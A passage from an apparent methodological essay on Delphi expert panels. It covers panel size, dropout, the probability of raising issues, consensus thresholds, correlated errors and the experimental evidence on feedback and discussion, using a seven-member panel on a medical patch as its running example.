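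Sometimes a whole kind of expert is missing. None of the 77 applicants for the German cancer panel was a radiation oncologist, so the organisers had to ask the specialty's society to nominate an adviser. Groups also respond at different rates. In *Correspondence between primary and secondary care about patients with cancer*, a Delphi study of letters between doctors, 69 per cent of patient representatives completed at least most of the questions in both rounds, against 42 per cent of GPs and 41 per cent of specialists. At those rates, inviting equal numbers from each group would have produced a panel with more patient representatives than GPs or specialists.

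Writers on the method disagree about how many panellists then drop out. Okoli and Pawlowski expect very few to do so once they have given a spoken promise, whereas Khodyakov and colleagues warn of heavy losses. In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, 90.6 per cent of those who completed the first round also completed the second. Even at that high rate, a small panel could still easily lose members. If each of seven panellists independently had a 90.6 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that all seven would finish is about 50 per cent (0.906⁷), and the chance of losing two or more is about 14 per cent.

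The alarm item shows what losing two people can do. The second ratings were 2, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. Suppose two of the seven panellists had left before that round and the others had rated exactly as they did. There are 21 possible pairs of leavers:

- If the engineer and the lactate researcher leave, all five remaining ratings are 7 or more, and agreement is 100 per cent.
- In 10 of the pairs, one of those two leaves along with someone who rated the item highly. Agreement is then four out of five, or 80 per cent.
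- In the other 10, both leavers are people who rated it highly. Agreement falls to three out of five, or 60 per cent.

The item passes in 11 of the 21 cases at a threshold of 75 per cent, which the full panel did not reach, and fails in the other 10 even at 70 per cent, which the full panel met. The median is 7 in all 21 cases.

When a panellist leaves, the loss of knowledge is worse than the effect on the arithmetic. Each member of the patch panel is the only one with their kind of expertise, so if the regulator leaves, nobody left knows how regulators think. Okoli and Pawlowski aim for 18 people when they need 10, so their panel can lose some members. A study with seven seats should at least recruit a second person for each of the two or three kinds of knowledge it most needs. Both people should answer from the first round, because a replacement who joins later has no first rating to reconsider.

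Telling candidates the workload in advance probably also helps to keep them on the panel. Okoli and Pawlowski tell them to expect up to six questionnaires of about 15 minutes, each due back within three days. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest fees, public acknowledgement or co-authorship, with the same payment for everyone. However, a 2021 review they cite found that only 8 per cent of Delphi studies described any incentive. When panellists leave anyway, the organisers should ask them why, and report their last ratings and type of work alongside the final result.

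## What probability theory says about a panel of seven

The patch panel's members propose issues in the opening round and vote on items in later rounds. For some items they may also estimate a number, such as the share of alarms that will be false. Seven people may be enough for one of these tasks and far too few for another, so each needs its own calculation. The simplest formulas assume that the panellists are a random sample of all the relevant experts and answer independently. Delphi organisers don't choose panellists at random, and the answers are no longer independent after the first round, but the formulas give a baseline for judging how much harm this does.

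### Finding the issues

Suppose a share p of all experts would raise a certain issue when asked the opening questions. An expert drawn at random fails to raise it with probability 1 − p, and n independent experts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one raises it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For seven people and an issue that one expert in ten would raise, this is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

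| Share of experts who would raise the issue | Chance that at least one of seven does | Chance that at least two of seven do | People needed for a 95% chance of one mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 4% | 59 |
| 10% | 52% | 15% | 29 |
| 20% | 79% | 42% | 14 |
| 30% | 92% | 67% | 9 |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 5 |

A panel of seven will almost certainly raise any issue that half of all experts would raise. If there were 40 rarer issues, each of which one expert in ten would raise, the panel would raise about 21 of them on average.

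The table also shows the chance of two mentions, because a single mention may be a mistake or a sales pitch. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offered a calculator based on the same reasoning, because existing guidelines ranged from about 2 people to over 400. They calculate that a study needs 29 people for an 80 per cent chance of hearing at least twice about an issue that 10 per cent of people would raise.

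Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems with Fugard and Potts' (2015)*, object that the model rests on flawed assumptions about this kind of analysis, and fear that funders and editors will use it to judge sample sizes. The patch study gives their objection some support. If its organisers had merged all the remarks about alarms into one issue, instead of keeping "too many false readings" separate, more experts would have counted as raising that issue, and the panel would have looked more thorough. Organisers can use the formula to get a rough idea of what seven people will miss, but not to show that a list is complete.

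The simple formula also overstates how many issues a panel will find when some are much better known than others. Suppose that 20 per cent of experts raise the average issue, but that half the issues are each raised by 35 per cent of experts and the other half by 5 per cent. Seven people would find 95 per cent of the common issues and 30 per cent of the rare ones, which is 63 per cent overall instead of 79. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) cites a model in which it takes 36 people, rather than the 11 given by the simple formula, to find 90 per cent of items that are each raised by an average of 20 per cent of people.

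For the same average chance of raising an issue, a panel is more likely to find it if its members differ. Suppose one panellist has an 80 per cent chance of raising an issue and the other six have 10 per cent each. The average is 20 per cent, and the chance that nobody raises it is 0.2 × 0.9⁶, or 11 per cent. The panel therefore finds the issue 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent if every member had a 20 per cent chance. This supports giving each seat to a different kind of expert.

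Whether reserving seats works depends on which kinds of expert get them. Of the 76 people on the patch team's list, 11 are nurses and 3 are patients. If every nurse would raise a certain issue and nobody else would, a panel of seven drawn at random would find the issue 68 per cent of the time, while a panel with a reserved nursing seat would always find it. A random panel would include a patient 25 per cent of the time, but the actual panel has no seat for patients and would never find an issue that only patients know about.

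*(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) uses simulations to compare random selection with two kinds of purposive selection, one requiring each new source to add at least one new piece of information and the other requiring it to add as many as possible. Purposive selection needed far fewer sources when each piece of information was rare, but it found each piece fewer times, which leaves less chance to catch errors. The simulations assume that researchers can roughly foresee what the next person will add. They often can for an established industry, but for a two-year-old patch they may not know which kinds of people have noticed a problem. The missing patients show that a panel that leaves out the wrong group can do worse than random selection, which is the worst case in van Rijnsoever's scheme.

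Organisers can also raise p, since it depends on what people are willing to say and how thoroughly the questionnaire prompts them, as well as on what they know. Raising p from 10 to 20 per cent helps about as much as enlarging the panel from 7 people to 15. An easy way to do this is to ask for a full list instead of a few answers, which Weller and colleagues found helped even small groups to name most of the prominent ideas.

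The overlap between panellists' lists gives a rough estimate of how many issues they have missed. The method was developed to estimate the size of hidden populations, and Weller and colleagues apply it to lists. If the nurse names 12 issues and the engineer names 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. Together they have named 18, so about 12 remain. The calculation assumes that matches occur by chance. Issues that are obvious to everyone add extra matches and make the estimate too low, while people from very different jobs may have few matches, which makes it too high.

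### Measuring agreement

On a panel of seven, each vote is worth 14.3 percentage points, and the only possible majorities are 57, 71, 86 and 100 per cent. A consensus threshold of 75, 80 or 85 per cent therefore requires six votes, while 70 per cent requires five.

Suppose experts at large are evenly split on an item, so that each panellist is as likely to agree as to disagree. The seven votes can fall in 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways. All seven agree in 1 of these, exactly six in 7, and exactly five in 21. At least six therefore agree in 8 of the 128 cases (6.25 per cent), and at least five in 29 (22.7 per cent). If the study also reports consensus when the same number reject an item, these chances double.

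The 6.25 per cent risk of false agreement applies to each item, so at least one false agreement becomes more likely as the panel rates more items. Suppose the panel rates 30 items and experts in general are evenly split on every one. On average, about two would pass at the 75 per cent threshold and about seven at the 70 per cent threshold. If the items are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 75 per cent threshold is 86 per cent. In practice, items tend to pass or fail together, because someone who is optimistic about alarms may also be optimistic about batteries and costs. This doesn't change the average number of false agreements, but it makes the number vary more from panel to panel.

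A more realistic list would include some items that experts agree on. Suppose that 90 per cent of experts accept 15 of the 30 items and are evenly split on the other 15. At the 75 per cent threshold, which requires six votes, about 13 of the accepted items and one of the split items would pass on average. At 70 per cent, which requires five, nearly all of the accepted items would pass (14.6 on average), along with 3.4 split ones, so about one reported agreement in five would be false. A panel of seven has no threshold between five votes and six, so the choice is between missing more real agreements and reporting more false ones.

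A fixed percentage also gives different protection on different panels, because organisers have to round it up to a whole number of votes.

| Panel size | Votes needed at 75% | Chance that an evenly split item passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 6 | 14.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 9.0% |
| 12 | 9 | 7.3% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 23 | 0.3% |

Adding an eighth panellist more than doubles the risk, because six votes are still enough. Organisers who expect someone to drop out should therefore state both the percentage and the number of votes they will require at each possible panel size.

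A vote of six to one establishes little about experts in general. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of experts who agree with the item runs from about 42 to 99.6 per cent. If only 42 per cent agreed, six or more votes out of seven would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and if 99.6 per cent agreed, six or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval includes shares below half, so most experts might disagree with the panel. For a unanimous panel, the interval runs from 59 to 100 per cent, so a majority on the other side is unlikely.

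These intervals assume a very large population of experts. A new technology may have only a few, which narrows the intervals a little. If only 20 people in the world understood the patch and the organisers had drawn seven of them at random, a unanimous vote would imply that at least 14 of the 20 (70 per cent) agreed. A vote of six to one would imply that at least 10 did.

### The RAND/UCLA rules for disagreement

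The RAND/UCLA method has a separate test for disagreement. It divides the nine-point scale into three regions (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and counts how many ratings fall in each. Fitch and colleagues allow panels of 7 to 15 people, but their table of rules covers only panels of 8 to 16. The row for seven in the table below comes from applying their statistical version of the rules, which works for panels of any size.

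| Panel size | Disagreement: ratings needed in both 1–3 and 7–9 | Agreement: most ratings allowed outside the median's region |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (calculated) | At least 3 in each | 2 |
| 8 to 10 | At least 3 in each | 2 |
| 11 to 13 | At least 4 in each | 3 |
| 14 to 16 | At least 5 in each | 4 |

The statistical version tests two hypotheses about a large population of similar panellists: that 90 per cent would rate the item from 1 to 6, and that 90 per cent would rate it from 4 to 9. The panel disagrees if its ratings reject both hypotheses at the 10 per cent level. If only 10 per cent of the population gave high ratings (7 to 9), a panel of seven would include two or more high raters 15 per cent of the time, but three or more only 2.6 per cent of the time. Rejecting the first hypothesis therefore takes three high ratings, and rejecting the second takes three low ones (1 to 3). A similar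 test for agreement allows at most two ratings outside the region containing the median.

The patch's alarm item, with second ratings of 2, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, counts as agreement under this rule but fails at a 75 per cent threshold, so a study that reports "agreement" has to specify which test it used.

The condition for disagreement, three ratings at each end of the scale, is much harder for a panel of seven to meet than a panel of nine, because only one of the seven can give a rating anywhere else. Suppose that 40 per cent of all experts would give a low rating, 40 per cent a high one and 20 per cent something in between. Nine panellists drawn at random from these experts would meet the condition 54 per cent of the time, but seven would meet it only 23 per cent of the time. Fifteen panellists, who need five ratings at each end, would meet it 57 per cent of the time. A finding of "no disagreement"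 from a panel of seven is therefore very weak evidence that experts are not divided.

Organisers could require only two ratings at each end, and would then detect this division 69 per cent of the time. But if 70 per cent of experts gave high ratings, 15 per cent middling ones and 15 per cent low ones, organisers would find disagreement 28 per cent of the time under the looser rule, compared with 6 per cent under the stricter one.

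Fitch and colleagues also describe a newer measure from researchers in Madrid, which applies to any panel size. Under this measure, a panel disagrees if the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its ratings is greater than 2.35 + 1.5a, where a is how far the midpoint between those percentiles lies from 5. This limit rises when ratings lean towards one end, because a wide spread is then less likely to mean that the panel has split into two opposed groups.

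The result can still depend on one person. For ratings of 1, 1, 4, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the percentiles are 3.4 and 8, by the rule that Microsoft Excel uses. The distance between them is 4.6, which is above the limit of 3.4, so the panel disagrees. If the third panellist gives a 5 instead of a 4, the distance falls to 3.8 and the limit rises to 4.0, so the panel no longer disagrees. Under the counting rule, there is no disagreement in either case. The measure also wasn't designed for panels of seven, because the Madrid researchers chose its constants to match the old rules on panels of 9, 12 and 15. It is a useful warning sign for a panel of seven, but the ratings themselves should be checked when an item is close to the limit.

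### Averaging estimates

When panellists estimate a number, the average of even a small group's estimates can be noticeably more accurate than one person's. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus a random error and a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error because one person's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate. The reduction is smaller when people make the same errors.

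Let each expert's error have variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if there is no bias), and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent experts who would do as well as n correlated ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

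| Correlation between errors | Seven experts are worth | Seventy experts are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 70 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r. Seven independent experts would reduce the typical error to 38 per cent of one expert's. At a correlation of 0.3, seven experts reduce it only to 63 per cent, and seventy would reduce it only to 56 per cent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the problem for any joint distribution of errors, focusing on normally distributed ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

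Robin Hogarth had approached the problem from another direction in 1978, by asking how many experts a decision-maker should consult. Hogarth measured an expert's validity, which is the correlation between their estimates and the truth over many questions. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Hogarth's formula for the validity of the group's average:

group validity = v√n / √[1 + (n − 1)c]

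Here v is the experts' average validity and c is the average correlation between their estimates. If v is 0.5 and c is 0.4, seven experts have a group validity of 0.72 and seventy have 0.78. Hogarth concluded that adding someone who thinks differently from the rest can be better than adding the person with the best individual record.

The two formulas have the same form, and Broomell and Budescu treat them as essentially equivalent, but c measures how similar the experts' estimates are, whereas r measures how similar their errors are. Two excellent forecasters will give similar answers because both are close to the truth. Broomell and Budescu collected high correlations, ranging from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If these are correlations between estimates, putting them into the first formula would make large panels look more wasteful than they are.

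Thirteen employees of the publisher Time Inc. forecast the advertising pages sold by *Time* magazine, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Ashton and Ashton (1985) found in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* that the average error fell from 10.52 per cent for one forecaster to 7.45 per cent for seven and 7.19 per cent for all thirteen. The first formula gives almost exactly these results for an error correlation of 0.42.

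Experts give similar answers mainly because they have similar information. Broomell and Budescu model each expert as someone who weighs several cues, such as test results or past sales, and adds random noise. In this model, two experts who have no cue in common still give correlated answers if their cues are correlated. The sensor engineer might rely only on bench tests and the nurse only on alarm counts from intensive care. If those two sources have a correlation of 0.5, the two experts' estimates have the same correlation before noise is added. Noise lowers the correlation, so a low correlation may mean only that some panellists answered carelessly.

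A literature summary gives every panellist the same cues. Suppose it raises the correlation between seven panellists' errors from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts each person's error variance by 30 per cent. Each panellist becomes more accurate, but the variance of their average rises by about 27 per cent. With this change in correlation, the summary would have to cut individual variance by 45 per cent to keep the variance of the average from rising. The organisers of the patch study could avoid the problem by asking for numerical estimates both before and after sending the summary.

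If every panellist's estimate contains the same bias, the average contains it too, however many people the organisers add. Suppose that 40 per cent of the patch's alarms will be false, but that everyone has read the manufacturer's optimistic tests and guesses 15 points too low on average, with a typical random error of 20 points. Counting both bias and random error, one person's estimate is typically wrong by 25 points, the average of seven people's estimates by 17 and the average of seventy by 15.

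The larger panel would also look much more reliable. Based on the spread of the answers, the average of seventy estimates would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The interval would centre on about 25 per cent and almost never include the true figure of 40. For seven people the margin would be about 18 points, and the interval would include the true figure more often than not. The only remedies for a shared bias are people who don't have it or facts that correct it, such as an independent test of the patch.

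### Panellists who are neither random nor independent

The formula for correlated errors does not require randomly selected experts, because it concerns the errors of whoever is on the panel. The discovery formula also remains useful without random selection if each panellist has their own chance of raising an issue and answers the opening round alone. The false-consensus figures and the confidence intervals depend much more on random selection.

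If experts at large are evenly split on the patch, but supporters are twice as likely as opponents to accept an invitation, two-thirds of those who accept will be supporters. The chance that at least six of seven panelists support the patch then rises from 6.25 to 26 per cent. The calculated interval does not account for this, because it reflects only the chance variation in a random draw.

Nominations can produce a lopsided panel even if they favour neither side on average. Colleagues who trained together tend to vote alike, so one set of nominations may produce a panel of enthusiasts and another a panel of sceptics. If the correlation between any two panellists' votes is 0.3, the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of such clustering, gives a 23 per cent chance that at least six of the seven will vote for an item on which experts as a whole are evenly split.

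After the first round, the panellists also influence one another. Three of the seven initially rated the alarm item 7 or higher (43 per cent), and five did so after reading the feedback (71 per cent). The exact 95 per cent confidence interval moves from 10–82 per cent to 29–96 per cent, although the organisers have not asked anyone new. The second ratings may well be better informed, but they are no longer seven independent pieces of evidence about what other experts think. They are the outcome of one discussion, and organisers would need to run more panels to find out how much such outcomes vary. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) warns that the people who drop out may be the dissenters, which can make agreement look stronger than it is.

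Feedback can also narrow the spread of estimates without making the group's answer better. If every panellist moved 30 per cent of the way towards the group's median, about the average shift in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, the estimates would stay in the same order. The median would therefore not change, but the interquartile range would shrink by 30 per cent, making the panel look more certain.

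## Experiments on group size, feedback and discussion

Feedback narrows the spread of a panel's answers. To test whether it also makes them more accurate, researchers have to ask questions whose answers they can check. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes 11 such experiments that RAND ran in 1968. Paid students, most from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The 14 groups had 11 to 30 members each. A group usually answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and then answered again.

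The students' guesses at the same figure often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error as a ratio. A group's error is the absolute value of ln(median guess ÷ true answer). It is 0 if the median is exactly right, about 0.7 if the median is half or double the true answer, and about 1.1 if it is a third or triple.

### Group size in RAND's data

Average error fell as groups grew, and it was still falling at 29 people, the largest size on Dalkey's graph. Dalkey formed these groups by drawing at random from answers that students had already given, so a "group of seven" was seven recorded numbers and their median. The curve therefore shows how much it helps to pool separate answers, but not what happens when people read one another's answers.

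Dalkey measured replicability, which he called reliability, in the same way. For each group size, his team drew pairs of groups at random, took each group's median on 20 questions, and correlated the two sets of medians. The correlation rose with size, and between 3 and 11 people it rose in roughly a straight line, which Dalkey could not explain. The reliability of seven people was therefore about halfway between that of three and that of eleven, and the benefit of adding members had not begun to level off. However, both groups in each pair came from one pool of similar students, and Dalkey thought that small advisory groups were probably never chosen at random in practice. Two real panels from different networks of colleagues might well agree less than these groups did.

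Some of the error apparently came from a bias the students shared rather than from the size of the group. Dalkey calculated how far the median of a group of 14 would miss the true figure by chance if the students' answers were scattered evenly around it. The actual errors were clearly larger.

Dalkey also considered another explanation, that people who give a single number hide much of their uncertainty. In two experiments, students instead gave a low, a middle and a high estimate. When Dalkey combined these into one distribution for each question, it was on average three times as wide as the spread of single estimates, enough to account for nearly all the excess error. If so, seven similar estimates may make a panel look surer than its members are.

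### Real groups of different sizes

Few researchers have varied the size of groups whose members actually exchanged answers. Brockhoff did so in 1973 and described the experiment in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, a chapter in *The Delphi Method*, edited by Linstone and Turoff (1975). Brockhoff randomly assigned 32 employees of local banks in Kiel, Germany, to Delphi groups of 5, 7, 9 and 11, which worked at computer terminals for five rounds per question. The three smaller groups each answered ten questions about financial facts from about six months earlier and made ten forecasts, mostly for the next six months. The group of 11 had time for only eight of each.

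The table shows the typical error of each group's median, as a percentage of the true figure.

| Group size | Facts, round 1 | Facts, round 3 | Forecasts, round 1 | Forecasts, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 28 | 28 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 44 | 43 |
| 9 | 22 | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| 11 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 10 |

The group of seven was the best of the four on facts and the worst on forecasts, and the reverse was true of the group of 11. Brockhoff concluded that size and accuracy had no general relationship. There was only one group of each size, and the computer drew each group's questions at random from a larger stock, so the results may depend mostly on who was in each group and which questions it was asked. The groups also ranked in nearly the same order as their best individual members.

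Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, studied 324 undergraduates, including seven Delphi groups of 3, six of 7 and six of 11. The students worked on four problems, such as estimating the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. They gave an estimate and a reason, read everyone else's, and then estimated twice more. Group size had no significant effect on accuracy or confidence. Members of the smallest groups were more likely to think that more people would have helped, and members of groups of 11 felt less free to contribute than those in groups of 7.

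This is weak evidence that size makes no difference. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, the formula for correlated errors predicts that going from 3 people to 7 reduces the typical error by 13 per cent, and going from 7 to 11 reduces it by only another 5 per cent. An experiment with six or seven groups of each size could easily miss effects that small. The results are compatible with RAND's falling curve, but suggest that adding four people to a panel of seven would improve a numerical estimate only slightly.

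### Questionnaires against discussion

In the RAND experiment with groups closest in size to a small panel, ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire, over four rounds. In the discussions, which were unusually orderly, a randomly chosen leader had the group list what it knew, work out the answer in several ways, and compare the results before trying to agree. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion group's answer on the other 7.

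This difference is not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, questionnaires would do better on at least 13 of 20 questions about 13 per cent of the time. Dalkey reports that one rank-based analysis found a significant advantage for questionnaires, but he relied mainly on the agreement between this experiment and others.

Dalkey's team suspected that five people might already be too many for a good discussion, so they tried groups of two and three. Twenty-three students answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The second answers improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The students then discussed the questions in their small groups and answered a third time. This improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8, so the discussion did almost no good overall.

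Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups free to choose their own procedure were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups meet to discuss a few of the indices. The Delphi groups' forecasts got worse in 7 of 9 cases, but the other groups' forecasts got better in 6 of 9. This makes it hard to say that discussion is harmful in itself. People who had already exchanged answers may have had little left to gain from discussing them.

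The German bankers later took part in discussion groups as well, and the results were again mixed. By the third round, the Delphi groups' typical error on facts was 13 per cent, against 17 per cent for the discussion groups, but on forecasts it was 21 per cent, against 16. The discussion groups had 4, 7, 8 and 10 members, but Brockhoff noticed that some members hardly took part. One person in the group of eight rarely spoke, and in the group of ten, two never gave an opinion and a third seldom did. Both groups were therefore in effect discussions among about seven people, whereas a questionnaire gets an answer from every member.

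### Who changes their mind

After seeing the median and quartiles, Dalkey's groups improved their median on 89 questions, worsened it on 51 and left it unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it moved closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time, though the improvements were mostly small. Answering again without feedback did not help. Students who answered a second time after a day improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 9, and a group that waited half an hour improved it on 4 and worsened it on 7.

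This is partly because the students who kept their answers had been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true figure is 100. Half the group give answers that average 100, and they keep them. The other half give answers that average 200, so the whole group's average is 150. If the second half then move halfway towards the group's average, to an average of 175, the group's average falls to 137.5, which is closer to the true figure even though nobody has learned anything about the question.

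This can't explain all of the improvement, because a median moves only if somebody crosses it. Dalkey found a second, weaker effect. Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to move more. Feedback seems to have prompted some of them to use knowledge they had not used the first time.

The first effect depends on the people who keep their estimates being right more often than those who change them. That is plausible for students guessing almanac figures with nothing at stake. It is less certain on a technology panel, where someone like the patch's engineer may keep an estimate out of optimism about their own design, and feedback will still pull the group towards it.

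Dalkey also found that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, its second tended to be worse. He suggested that organisers might skip the second round for such questions if they could identify them.

### Numbers, reasons and facts

The RAND experiments found no benefit from sending out reasons as well as numbers, though many Delphi organisers do so. In one experiment, students whose second answers lay outside the first round's interquartile range had to write down their reasons, which the whole group read before answering a third time. Between the first round and the third, the median improved on 8 questions and got worse on 11. In a comparison group that saw only numbers, it improved on 6 and got worse on 4. None of these differences was significant. The reasons apparently persuaded people to change their answers, since the median stayed the same on only 1 of the 20 questions,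 compared with 10 in the other group.

Giving groups facts had a much larger effect. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) reports a later series in which some groups received an extra fact before the second round. Their average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81, which means the typical answer went from being wrong by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of about 2.2. In the comparison groups, error fell only from 1.20 to 1.14.

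The contrast makes sense if the students' reasons contained little that the others did not already know. Dalkey expected quickly diminishing returns from "piling opinion on opinion", but thought hard information might be different. So for the patch panel, "nurses already silence the noisiest monitors" is worth circulating because it reports something a nurse has seen, whereas "training will deal with it" is only another opinion. Organisers could ask panellists which of their reasons come from observation or measurement.

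The bankers in Kiel could also explain their answers when these lay outside the quartiles, but they often didn't. The group of nine used 54 per cent of its opportunities to do so after the first round, and the group of five never used more than 23 per cent. Towards the end of a session, some people used the comment space to express impatience. Brockhoff found better accuracy on questions with more exchange only in the group of nine, which exchanged the most information.

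Reading other people's reasons can also make a group more confident without making it more accurate. In Boje and Murnighan's Delphi groups, the average estimate of Jupiter's diameter rose from about 96,000 miles to 173,000 over three trials, although the correct answer was 86,800. Some students claimed relevant expertise, such as an astronomy course. Average confidence across all four problems rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

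The Jupiter result is probably less bad than it looks, because Boje and Murnighan used the mean as the group's answer and a few very high guesses could have pulled it up. On a problem about body weight, the Delphi groups' average moved towards the right answer, and an analysis of absolute errors found no significant change from trial to trial. Students who worked alone also became more confident, from 3.1 to 3.5, so part of the rise came from answering the same question three times. The version published in 1982, *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, concludes that averaging separate individuals' estimates was somewhat more accurate than either kind of group interaction.

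### Why agreement is poor evidence of accuracy

Before any feedback, closer agreement tends to go with greater accuracy. In the RAND data, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of first answers. The relationship was loose for any single question, with a correlation of only 0.26.

Feedback weakens this evidence because it reduces the spread of answers much more than their error. Dalkey and Brown asked 151 students, in eight groups of about 20, to predict demographic, economic and political figures up to six months ahead, and later found the answers to 32 of the questions. When a group's median changed after feedback, it improved in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for almanac questions, but the average error fell by only about 4 per cent. On 29 of the 32 questions, the error grew relative to the spread, typically by a factor of 1.8.

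In Brockhoff's group of five, the spread of estimates narrowed on 80 per cent of forecasts between the first round and the fifth, but the typical error rose from 28 to 35 per cent. Across all his groups, Brockhoff saw little reason to continue beyond the third round.

Knowledgeable people may also agree less than others because they see more of the difficulties. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook, Chester Jones compared Delphi studies in four US Air Force organisations. On one question, the system planners, who were the best qualified to answer it, converged less than the three groups from laboratories.

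Organisers should therefore publish the first-round spread beside the final one, because it is the better guide to how uncertain the experts were.

### Self-rated competence

Dalkey's team ran several experiments to test whether a panel should give more weight to members who say they know a subject well. Students rated their confidence or competence, usually from 1 to 5. Those who rated themselves highest were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. The correlation between individuals' self-ratings and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups.

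But a group's average self-rating on a question was a useful guide to its accuracy on that question. When two groups rated the same 20 questions, their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.81, so the ratings reflected how hard the questions were as well as how self-assured the students were. The average rating and the spread of first-round answers together predicted accuracy better still. On questions where answers were close together and the average self-rating was 3 or more, the average error was 0.14, meaning the median was typically about 15 per cent out. When answers were equally close but the average rating was between 2.5 and 3, the error was 0.66, or nearly a factor of two.

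Dalkey and Brown found a stronger version of the same pattern in forecasts. The correlation between a group's average self-rating and its error was −0.60, compared with −0.46 for almanac questions. Among the bankers, however, the person who came closest to the truth often did not have the highest self-rating, and self-ratings largely followed years in banking. At group level, Brockhoff found a significant link between self-ratings and accuracy only for forecasts, and only in the groups of five and nine.

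For a panel of seven, self-ratings are therefore better suited to identifying questions the panel may answer poorly than to deciding whose answers should count more. If most of the patch panel rate themselves low on an item about sensor drift, the organisers have good reason to distrust the median and look for a measurement. They have much less reason to give the engineer's vote extra weight because of a self-rating of 5.

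### Sackman's critique and the answers to it

Most of these experiments had already been done when Sackman attacked the method in 1974, but they did not satisfy him. He compared Delphi practice with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association, and found that it fell short on sampling, question design, reliability and validity. Vague questions produced ambiguous results, and panellists gave snap judgements on complex issues. He also cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople. He argued that low cost and convenience did not justify using the method if its results were untrustworthy.

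The critique has limits, some of which Sackman acknowledged. He had not surveyed all the applications of Delphi, and he said he was suggesting, but had not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, such as simulation or trend extrapolation, and a method that falls short of professional standards can still be more accurate than what an organisation would use instead.

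Linstone and Turoff's handbook, which appeared a year later, instead treats a Delphi study as a way to structure communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem, and describes designing one as more of an art than a science. It ends with a checklist of eight pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling. From this point of view, many of Sackman's complaints are about badly run studies.

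This defence works for only some uses of the method. If organisers want a list of a technology's possible limitations, with reasons, they can judge the list by whether it is useful. Sackman himself accepted that the method might have value as an informal exercise of this kind. But if they publish a median as a forecast, they are making a claim about accuracy, and they still need to test it even if they describe the study as communication.

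Later experiments gave the method moderate support. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the studies that had measured its performance. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, whose members' separate answers are simply combined, in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. There was no consistent evidence that they did better than other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and many of the gains reported by RAND were small.

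The review also found that typical laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original idea, which makes it hard to generalise from them. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), published with the review, adds that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions, so readers could not tell which parts of the procedure improved accuracy.

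Lists of the method's successes also need some care. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) credits it with better results than uncontrolled discussion in three areas. One is Landeta's 2006 study of tourist spending in Catalonia, which is closer to practical forecasting than almanac questions. Another is a 1949 study of social and technological predictions, which predates the first Delphi study. According to Dalkey, RAND's early work of this kind was mainly about the statistical treatment of individual opinions, and controlled feedback came later, so the 1949 study is poor evidence for feedback.

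### From almanac questions to new technologies

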